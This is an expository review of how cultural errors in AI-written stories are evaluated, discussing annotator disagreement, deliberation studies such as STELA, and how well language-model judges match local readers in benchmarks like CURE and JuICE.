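**Keeping only unanimous marks**, as *JuICE* did, removes many false alarms but also many real errors. If three readers each independently have an even chance of noticing an error, all three will notice it only one time in eight, while at least one will notice it seven times in eight.

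Readers who agree can also both be wrong. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety and agreed on 511. A review against the guidelines changed 120 of the agreed labels, or 23.5%. Most of the changes were in a catch-all category, and outside it the review changed only about 7% of the agreed labels. The review also rejected both labels on 16% of the 489 posts where the annotators disagreed, so choosing between their labels would not have helped with those posts.

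**Modelling each annotator separately** means trying to predict how a particular person would rate a new text. It could spare the reader from Skardu from reading every story about Nauroz. However, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* and found that such predictions are worst for dissenters. For each standard deviation increase in a person's disagreement with the others, the average squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range. On a 100-point scale, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25.

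People who had supplied more ratings were not significantly easier to predict, so collecting more ratings from dissenters may not solve the problem. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This would often be bad advice for cultural evaluation, because such guidelines could remove the views an evaluator wants to keep.

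Modelling groups requires less data than modelling individuals. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one annotator had supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, too few to train a good model. Belay and colleagues could group annotators in 15 of their datasets, and in 11 of these a vote among group models did better than a vote among individual models, although the target was again the majority's label. A language model can also estimate what a group thinks. According to *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), one model's estimate of a group's view is often more accurate than the average of a small crowd of people. But a good estimate of the average view in Pakistan would not show what people in Skardu think.

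**Structured deliberation** lets dissenters explain themselves. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when this leads to agreement. They put online workers into groups of three with one dissenter each. The groups judged whether a product review was sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a place. Workers answered alone, discussed the case in writing under pseudonyms, then answered again in private. They could also call the case "irresolvable".

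Discussion made workers more accurate on the questions about places, which had known answers, but showing them how the others had voted did not. On both tasks, groups were less likely to resolve a case if they blamed the disagreement on personal taste or a fuzzy definition. By the study's statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were nearly nine times lower if everyone in the group blamed taste than if nobody did. So an evaluator can expect discussion to help more with the disagreement about Nauroz than with the one about stray cats. Schaekermann and colleagues also found little sign that groups simply followed the majority. Groups that began split two to one were about as likely to adopt the majority's answer as not.

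Groups can lose distinctions that their members make alone. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators who labelled sentences for hostility towards autistic people. Working alone, half of them called certain sentences ableist but not anti-autistic. When they labelled the same sentences as a group, they used only "anti-autistic". An evaluator should therefore keep the answers individuals gave before the discussion as well as the later ones.

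Simulated discussion is a poor replacement for talking to people. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers gave language models two experts' initial labels and had the models debate each case. The models reached the experts' actual consensus 47.6% of the time when they played the experts' personas and 52.1% when they did not.

### STELA: deliberation without a verdict

Deliberation does not have to end in a single answer. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked 44 people in the United States how a chatbot should behave. They held two sessions with each of four groups (women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants) and did not ask anyone to reach a consensus.

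1. Experts on hateful speech listed themes for each group, and the researchers used a language model to generate ambiguous chatbot conversations about them.
2. Each participant rated six to nine conversations alone, from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate", and gave reasons.
3. Participants discussed each conversation for the reasons behind their ratings, and then rated it again anonymously.
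4. Two researchers turned the comments into rules, and outside experts checked these against what participants had said.

The two researchers kept a rule even if only one of them had noticed it in the comments, so a single participant's objection could survive even though a vote would have removed it. The 38 STELA rules differed from those that AI companies wrote in 2022 and 2023. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the classifications of the STELA rules, compared with 4% for the rules of DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot and none for those of Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2.

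Some participants made thick judgements that a fact-checker would miss. In one conversation, the chatbot attributed the wage gap to women taking time out to have children. Participants in the women's groups said this might be accurate overall but left out women who cannot have children or choose not to.

STELA has drawbacks too. The researchers merged similar rules from different groups into general ones, which can hide which group asked for what. They also left conflicts between the rules unresolved, for example where avoiding harm would make the chatbot less helpful. Bergman and colleagues' article focuses on the rules, so it is not good evidence of how much discussion changes people's ratings.

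### When others reject the norm

The hardest disagreements arise when an insider's complaint depends on a norm that other people think is wrong. Suppose a story is set in a conservative town, and its heroine moves in with a man she hasn't married. One local reader marks the passage as an error because the heroine is "shameless". Another local reader thinks she has done nothing wrong and that the word is an insult. "Shameless" is much like "lewd", a thick term that many people refuse to use.

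The evaluator should first separate two claims that the complaint may contain. One is that the neighbours would disapprove, so a story in which nobody reacts is implausible. Both readers may accept this. The other is that the heroine deserves the disapproval, which only one of them believes. Both readers would find a story plausible if the neighbours gossiped and the narrator took the heroine's side, but the reader who thinks she deserves disapproval might still object to the narrator.

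Evaluators have good reasons to defer to that reader. She knows what the norm means in her town, and outsiders often mistake a practice they dislike for one that nobody could reasonably defend. She also has to live with how stories portray people like her. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes between letting experts choose an AI system's norms and letting the people affected choose them, and allows for mixtures. Alexandrova and Fabian argue for shared authority over contested measures, which supports involving the people affected. Bergman and colleagues add that marginalised people are used to others ignoring their experience, and an evaluator who overrules them may do the same.

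But deferring to "the community" doesn't settle a dispute within it. The second reader belongs to it too, so an evaluator who adopts the dominant norm sides against her. Qadri and colleagues cite the anthropologist Sherry Ortner's complaint that thin accounts overlook the internal politics of dominated groups. Bergman and colleagues, who generally favour deferring to participants, accept that people "do not always hold the most ethical or desirable preferences". Their experts found that some of the participants' rules conflicted with human rights or legal standards. Bergman and colleagues conclude that deferring to experts may sometimes be a necessary corrective.

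Critics can also be wrong, so they should give reasons that insiders can answer and apply the same standard to their own society. A participant in one of the Latino groups suggested a useful test by saying that it would be strange for a chatbot asked about the United States to bring up its "reputation for gun violence". An evaluator who wants every story about a conservative town to condemn its morals should ask whether she wants the same of stories about her own town.

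The evaluator can often report both judgements. Bergman and colleagues did something similar when they had experts review the rules against legal and human rights standards but kept the experts' comments out of the final ruleset. For the story, a report might state that nine of ten readers expected the neighbours to disapprove, four wanted the narrator to disapprove too, and three called the norm unjust. It should also include the readers' reasons.

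A developer who uses the results to train a model still has to decide, because the training will either discourage such heroines or not. The case for deferring to insiders is strongest on what the heroine's choice means locally and how people would react. It is much weaker on whether the narrator must agree with them, especially when the norm would keep some members of the community out of its stories. It would be a mistake to count the heroine herself as an error merely because most of the readers disapprove of her.

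### Who counts as an insider

All of these procedures depend on whom the evaluator recruits. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) places labelling tasks on a spectrum, from those that should collect many people's views to those that need experts, and treats lived experience as a form of expertise. Because expertise is specific to a subject, asking what someone is an insider to is more useful than asking whether she is an insider. An Indian participant told Qadri and colleagues that she would wear certain clothes in her village but not in the city. She could judge stories about both places, but many of her neighbours in each could not judge both.

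People in a diaspora are a common difficult case. A woman who grew up in Bradford with Pakistani parents is an insider to British Pakistani life, and perhaps to her family's wedding customs, but she may know little about Lahore today. Her parents may know the Lahore of their youth well and find nothing wrong with a story that is forty years out of date. One workshop participant complained that an image looked like "Pakistan from the 70s". An evaluator could ask the parents about a story set in the 1970s and a current resident about one set now. If the story is about emigrants, the woman from Bradford may be the best judge.

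Minorities within a group are easy to miss because they differ from place to place. Hindus are a minority in Pakistan, Muslims are a minority in India, and both are minorities in Sri Lanka. Broad labels can hide them even in a study of marginalised people. In STELA, for example, twelve participants represented all Southeast Asians, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are large and varied.

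An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing readers to suit the story. For the one set in Skardu, she could ask candidates where, how recently and with whom they have celebrated Nauroz, instead of asking whether they are Pakistani. She should also look for at least two people from any small group the story portrays, since one person cannot reveal a disagreement within it. Publishing details about the readers helps others interpret the marks, but in a small village a reader's age and religion may be enough to identify her. Before publishing, the evaluator should agree with each reader on what to include, particularly with the reader who said the heroine did nothing wrong.

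## Using language models as judges

Language models are far cheaper judges than people. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared the costs of marking errors in short texts such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions. Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60.

Two studies give nearly opposite impressions of how well language models judge cultural content. In one, GPT-5 scored explanations of cultural norms much as trained people did. In the other, even the best judges missed more than 40% of the errors that native speakers had confirmed.

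### Scoring explanations against a norm

*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. The models answered each item once with only a verdict and once with an explanation. GPT-5 then scored the explanations on a different quality for each dataset.

| Quality | Dataset | What the explanation must do | Scores of the ten models |
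|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | NormAd: etiquette scenarios | Include every essential part of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | SpecNorm: scenarios about an ethnic, religious or regional group | Give the group's own norm, not a broader one | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | CASA: requests that involve a cultural symbol | Interpret the symbol correctly | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | CultureBank: people's accounts of life in over 120 cultural groups | Connect the person, the situation and the norm logically | 0.30–0.81 |

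In one NormAd scenario, Michael empties his plate in Egypt. GPT-5 would be given the rule that guests should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. If an explanation included only the point that an empty plate looks greedy, it would fail on coverage because it leaves out abundance.

Vo and Koyejo describe the scores as running from 0 to 1, but in their published prompts they ask GPT-5 for a yes or a no. If the scoring followed those prompts, a coverage score of 0.50 means that half of a model's explanations included everything essential, not that a typical explanation included half of the norm.

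Three trained annotators rated 400 of the responses, 100 from each dataset, to check GPT-5's scores. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the quality being rated. GPT-5 and the annotators differed widely on 78 responses, most often over fine distinctions between subgroups. GPT-5 also tended to score long explanations too high for coherence. Adjusting for length raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81, although Vo and Koyejo don't mention checking this correction on new responses.

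The datasets cover up to 145 countries, and three people can't be insiders in more than a few of them. The audit is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 applies the rubrics as trained people do, but weak evidence that local people would agree with its scores.

### Finding errors without help

*JuICE* required its judges to find the errors themselves. The researchers collected 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked errors in each response. Native speakers then checked the marks, leaving 7,470 error spans. The researchers gave ten other models each request and response and asked them to mark any cultural or linguistic errors.

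A judge rarely marks exactly the same words as a person, so the researchers had to decide how much overlap counts as a match. They divided the number of words the two spans share by the number they cover together, and counted a result above 0.2 as a match. Suppose a native speaker marks the first 10 words of a sentence and the judge marks the seventh to the twelfth. The spans share 4 words and together cover 12, so the overlap is 4/12, or 0.33, and the judge is counted as having found the error.

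Three scores summarise the matches:

- **Precision** is the share of the judge's marks that match a confirmed error.
- **Recall** is the share of the confirmed errors that the judge finds.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.

If a text has 20 confirmed errors and a judge marks 25 spans, 10 of which match those errors, its precision is 0.40, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.44. A judge that marked only one span, and marked it correctly, would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.10.

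| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Recall also depended on the kind of error. The ranges below are for the six judges with the highest F1.

| Kind of error | Recall |
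|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes, such as a wrong word | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy: a checkable fact is wrong | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation | 0.25–0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing context | 0.19–0.31 |

In another test, the judges only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error. Most were right 78% to 85% of the time, but a judge that never reported an error would have been right about 82% of the time, because the published figures imply that about 18% of the sentences contained errors. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time but caught only 24% of the faulty sentences.

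### Why the results differ

GPT-5 probably did better than the models in *JuICE* because its task was easier. It wasn't a better judge, since its successor, GPT-5.5, reached an F1 of only 0.50 in *JuICE*. To score coverage, GPT-5 was given the norm and had to decide whether an explanation matched it. When a story mentions the pleasant scent of jasmine, a judge in *JuICE* has to recall what the scent means in Indonesia, recognize that this matters in the story, and mark the right words.

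*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the easier arrangement, as used in question answering. The judge receives a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the answer supplied. The judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

Later work supports this explanation. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice in everyday situations from 75 countries. Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were shown the documented norm for each situation and decided whether the advice fitted it. They agreed with three human annotators about 86% of the time, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73, although they are no stronger than the best judges in JuICE. But the human annotators also saw the norm, so the agreement again measures how well the judges compare advice with a norm, not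 how well they know a culture.

References also help on tasks unrelated to culture. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to choose the better of two responses. The models agreed with people 72.3% of the time with a standard prompt and no reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference response from GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it. Some of the gain came from better instructions, since the researchers' own prompt without a reference reached 73.7%. The models gained little from writing their own references, which led to only 73.3% agreement.

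These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the norm on cultural judging. A correlation of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.51 are on different scales, and locating a fault is harder than scoring a whole response, even for someone who knows the culture. In a direct test, the same judge would evaluate the same stories with and without the relevant local knowledge.

Supplying a norm also creates a new risk, because the norm may be wrong. When Arif and colleagues named only the country, 58% to 75% of the advice from three models fitted the documented norm. When they added a false norm, the figure fell to between 16% and 43%. The false norm often overrode correct knowledge in the models. In one experiment, the researchers stopped Gemma 3 12B from using the false norm internally, and the share of fitting answers rose from 14% to 67%. These were fairly small models giving advice, but a judge that defers to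 its instructions could likewise mark a story wrong because of an error on the etiquette website that supplied the norm.

### What CURE's scores can support

Vo and Koyejo conclude that coverage, specificity, connotation and coherence are independent abilities. But they measured each on only one dataset, so differences between the scores may come from the datasets. For example, CASA's symbols might be easier than SpecNorm's small communities. To separate differences in ability from differences between datasets, they would have to score all four qualities on the same responses.

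The existing scores suggest that some of these abilities are correlated, though ten models are too few to be sure. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored lowest on both connotation (0.54) and coherence (0.30), while Qwen3 235B scored highest on coherence (0.81) and was among the best on connotation.

They also claim that thin tests "systematically overestimate" cultural competence. Assessing this claim requires knowing how they averaged the F1 scores. Suppose that 65 of 100 scenarios describe acceptable behaviour and a model calls all of them acceptable. Micro F1 pools all the answers, which here gives the model's accuracy, 0.65. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each kind of answer, which are 0.79 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable", so it is 0.39.

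Bare verdicts had the higher micro F1 on most of the datasets, but the average macro F1 was 0.74 with explanations and 0.67 without. The models therefore had a lower macro F1 on the thin test than on the thick one, which fits poorly with the claim that thin tests overestimate them. Asking for reasons may have helped the models with the rarer answers. The scoring also differed, because a program compared the bare verdicts with an answer key while GPT-5 assessed the longer responses.

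The better evidence for the claim is that models with 75% to 82% accuracy often gave explanations that failed GPT-5's criteria. But an explanation has to meet a stricter standard than a yes-or-no answer, which partly accounts for the lower scores. Some of NormAd's rules also don't apply to the scene, so a model that sensibly explained why Alex may share his lunch would leave out the irrelevant rule about compliments and could fail on coverage.

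### How to read an F1 of 0.51

*JuICE* scores judges against a set of errors that no single person found. Its human annotators identified an average of 2.26 errors per response, whereas the final set has 7.1. A reader working alone therefore found at most about a third of the errors, a lower recall than the best judges had. Many of the others came from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and people only confirmed them, so the 0.51 does not mean that the judges notice half as much as a native speaker.

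People also disagree about what counts as an error. A second annotator accepted 87% of the errors the first had marked in the Bengali responses, but only 64% in the American ones. Kasner and colleagues found that human marks can be unreliable even when the facts are available. They reviewed samples of marks and judged 45% of the crowdworkers' marks fully correct, about the same share as for the models.

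Because JuICE kept only unanimous marks, some of the judges' apparent false alarms are probably real errors that one annotator rejected or nobody noticed. This lowers the judges' measured precision. The effect on recall is harder to predict, because the errors that everybody accepts may be easier to find than most, or just less controversial.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 may also have had an advantage, because earlier models from the same companies helped find the errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only the errors that people had found. The highest recall was 0.48, and the judges still did worse on thick errors than on thin ones. The highest F1 fell to 0.26, but this figure is misleading because a real error found by a judge counts as a false alarm if only a model had found it before.

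The results for separate categories also depend on a model. Annotators explained each error in their own words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the category. On a sample of 191 errors, its choices agreed with a person's at a kappa of 0.56, close to the 0.59 between two people. The categories are therefore about as reliable as human labels, which weren't very consistent themselves.

"Missing context" is an especially mixed category. It includes a list of Indonesia's minority religions that omits Catholicism and Confucianism, which anyone could check against the six religions that the government recognises. It also includes a fan holding a soda in a Seoul sports bar, where most people would drink beer, though the soda could equally count as something that doesn't fit the setting. Kasner and colleagues warn that marking spans is a poor way to record omissions, because the judge has to highlight existing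 words to report that something is missing. The low recall for missing context may be partly due to this.

The annotators came mainly from universities. In South Korea, eight of the ten were under 25 and nine were women, while in Bangladesh 13 of the 14 were men. They may have missed things that an older farmer or a middle-aged housewife would notice, and a language model judge would get no credit for identifying them.

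Comparing judges' scores between countries is also risky. The average F1 of 14 judges was 0.42 for Bangladesh in Bengali and 0.21 for the United States. This gap is weak evidence that the models understand Bangladesh better, because the Bengali responses contained many simple language mistakes, which judges find easily, whereas half of the errors in the American responses were thick. Comparing languages within a country is fairer. In South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, judges caught a larger share of the thick errors in English responses than in local-language ones, although the errors may not have been equally hard to find.

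### Checking claims and matching norms

An evaluator who distrusts a judge's own knowledge could check stories against outside sources, and *JuICE* tests this in two ways. The norm-matching test used 210 responses to requests based on CultureBank. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each response agreed with the norm behind the request, and found that 98 did. Those 98 still contained an average of 6.1 confirmed errors each, compared with 8.6 in the others.

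One response about Korean desserts said that modern bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Gemini matched this response to the norm that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. Korean annotators objected that nobody there makes such desserts. The response was consistent with a general truth about Korean food but wrong about these particular sweets.

For claim checking, a model first wrote out what each sentence implies about the country. For example, one sentence said that a girl in Bangladesh "hurried downstairs" to breakfast, and the model extracted the claim that multi-storey houses are common there. It extracted 15,134 claims in total, and another step looked for evidence for each. A sentence counted as faulty if it contained an unsupported claim.

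| Source of evidence | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles about the country | 73% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Google Search | 20% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Wikipedia has little information about everyday life in these countries, so the checker wrongly flagged many claims. A web search has the opposite problem, since it can find support for almost anything. Some of the low recall may come from language mistakes, which no check of cultural claims could detect.

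But 2,122 sentences contained both a claim that the search supported and an error that annotators had marked. For example, one response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but used the word in a passage about funerals as though it meant mourning for the dead. *Han* is a much broader feeling with roots in Korean history. Someone who checked only the definition would have missed this error.

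### Prompting a judge with thick categories

JuICE also tested whether judges do better when told what kinds of error to look for. The researchers gave Gemma 4 31B definitions of the error categories, examples of each, or both.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cultural or linguistic errors | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| With examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
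| With definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| With examples from all categories | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| With definitions and examples | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

The best prompt raised F1 by only 0.01, less than F1 usually varies between runs. The judge found more errors but also raised more false alarms. Average F1 fell slightly for two Gemini judges with the added guidance.

The guidance did change which errors the judges found. With both definitions and examples, Gemma's recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. For the Gemini judges, recall rose by 10 to 12 points for thick cultural errors but barely changed for plain language mistakes. If the guidance had only made the judges more likely to flag errors in general, recall should have risen for every kind of error. An evaluator might accept the extra false alarms if insiders will check the errors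 the judge marks, but the guidance adds almost nothing when the judge's score is final.

The judges still missed many thick errors after reading the definitions. McDowell's view that an outsider can't apply a thick term from a description alone would explain this result, but missing knowledge would explain it just as well. A judge that lacks knowledge of jasmine at Javanese funerals will overlook the error however well it understands the word "connotation". *JuICE* makes the similar point that a prompt can't supply cultural knowledge that a model lacks.

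The definitions also use evaluative language, unlike the value-free descriptions McDowell had in mind. One defines incoherence as a combination that is "jarring, awkward, or highly unnatural", and another describes responses with missing context as "hollow". The definitions rely on the judge sharing the insiders' reaction and include no list of features to check.

Researchers could adapt the test for human outsiders to language model judges, giving one group the relevant local facts and another group both the facts and the local readers' values. If the facts alone were enough for judges to predict the local readers' complaints, the problem would be missing knowledge. If only the second group could predict the complaints, the result would fit both McDowell's view and Elstein and Hurka's.

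Some evidence suggests that judges have a problem with values as well as facts. *Jury Duty* (2026) studied judges of text and images on questions where the right answer depends on the culture. For example, people in mainland China see convenience stores as a reliable source of fresh meals, while people elsewhere associate such food with low quality. The judges leaned towards one group's preferences, and giving them a cultural persona or examples from a particular group did not remove this bias. A judge could describe both attitudes to convenience-store food and still grade a story by one of them. The paper recommends comparing judges with several groups of people and reporting each result separately, which would at least make the bias visible.

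### How the dimensions changed meaning

Studies of thick evaluation share many terms but don't always use them in the same sense. The table traces the dimensions from Qadri and colleagues' work on images of South Asia to the explanations in CURE and the error spans in JuICE. The last column gives the closest fault from Ochieng and colleagues' list, which they based on African stories.

| Dimension | Images | Explanations | Error spans | African stories |
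|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A particular thing looks wrong | The verdict differs from the reference | A checkable fact is wrong | Hallucination, such as describing a dance as a food |
| Missingness | Something people expect is absent | Part of a written norm is absent ("coverage") | Essential context is absent | Omission |
| Specificity | Details belong to the wrong subculture | The explanation gives a broad norm and not the subgroup's | A custom or trait is too broad, too narrow or mixed with another | Substitution from another community |
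| Coherence | The parts clash with each other or with local norms | The reasoning doesn't connect person, situation and norm | Real cultural elements clash in this setting | Norm violation, such as wearing a hat in a hospital |
| Connotation | The image suggests something unwelcome | The explanation misreads a symbol | The text mishandles emotional or symbolic weight | Stereotyping, in part |

The meaning of coherence changed most. In the Pakistan workshop, the objection to the picnic-like protest was that the scene didn't make social sense. CURE uses "coherence" to mean the logical structure of an explanation. A model could therefore score well on coherence by explaining clearly why the women should dress differently, and might still write the picnic into its own story.

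Replacing missingness with coverage narrowed the criterion. The Sri Lankan participant needed no list to notice that the beaches were missing, but GPT-5 could detect an omission only if the norm it received included the missing part.

*JuICE* stays closer to the original dimensions, but its categories don't exactly match those for the Indian stories. *JuICE* puts stereotypes under specificity, whereas Bhagat and colleagues would call many of them clichés. Ochieng and colleagues have separate labels for using the wrong dialect or form of address and for a picture that contradicts the text. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from CURE's fairly high coherence scores that a judge will detect incoherent scenes, or compare "specificity" across studies without reading the definitions.

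### Judges in five African communities

In their recent study of illustrated African stories, Ochieng and colleagues had five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, score the stories from 0 to 100 with the same rubric that local readers used. The judges received no examples from the communities. The study measured agreement among the readers with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

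| Community | Agreement among readers | Correlation between judges and readers |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

The judges did very well for Luo without any supplied norms, which complicates the explanation based on those norms. Scoring a whole story may be much easier than locating its faults. The stories also came from seven models of very different sizes, so recognising weak writing may account for some of a judge's correlation. The AmaXhosa readers agreed with one another about as much as the Luo readers did, so disagreement among readers can't explain the poor results for AmaXhosa.

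A judge's scores can correlate highly with readers' scores and still be at the wrong level, because adding 40 points to every story's score leaves the correlation unchanged. The judges rated the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than local readers did, giving scores in the 60s to stories that readers had rated at about 25. But GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. An evaluator who used GPT-5.5 to compare the two communities would therefore greatly overrate the Xichangana stories relative to the Kikuyu ones.

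A model that judges language quality well may still judge cultural accuracy badly. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a native Igbo expert on 1,238 answers about Igbo culture. The model and the expert agreed closely on language quality, with a kappa of 0.83, but kappa for cultural accuracy was below 0.12 because the model's scores were far too high. The expert was the only human rater and gave most answers the lowest score for accuracy, which tends to lower kappa. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model. Still, the contrast fits the advice in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) to treat linguistic and cultural competence as potentially independent.

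Companies have released stronger models since these tests, but nobody seems to have published JuICE scores for them. An evaluator who wants to use a newer judge can test it on a sample of stories that local readers have already marked. She should do this separately for each community and check the average difference in scores as well as the correlation.

She can also divide the work between models and people. Kasner and colleagues suggest letting models mark a text first and having people correct the marks. For cultural errors, it would be safer for insiders to read the story before they see the model's marks. In *JuICE*, thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found but only 24% of those GPT-5.1 found, so readers who start from the model's marks may miss errors like the jasmine.
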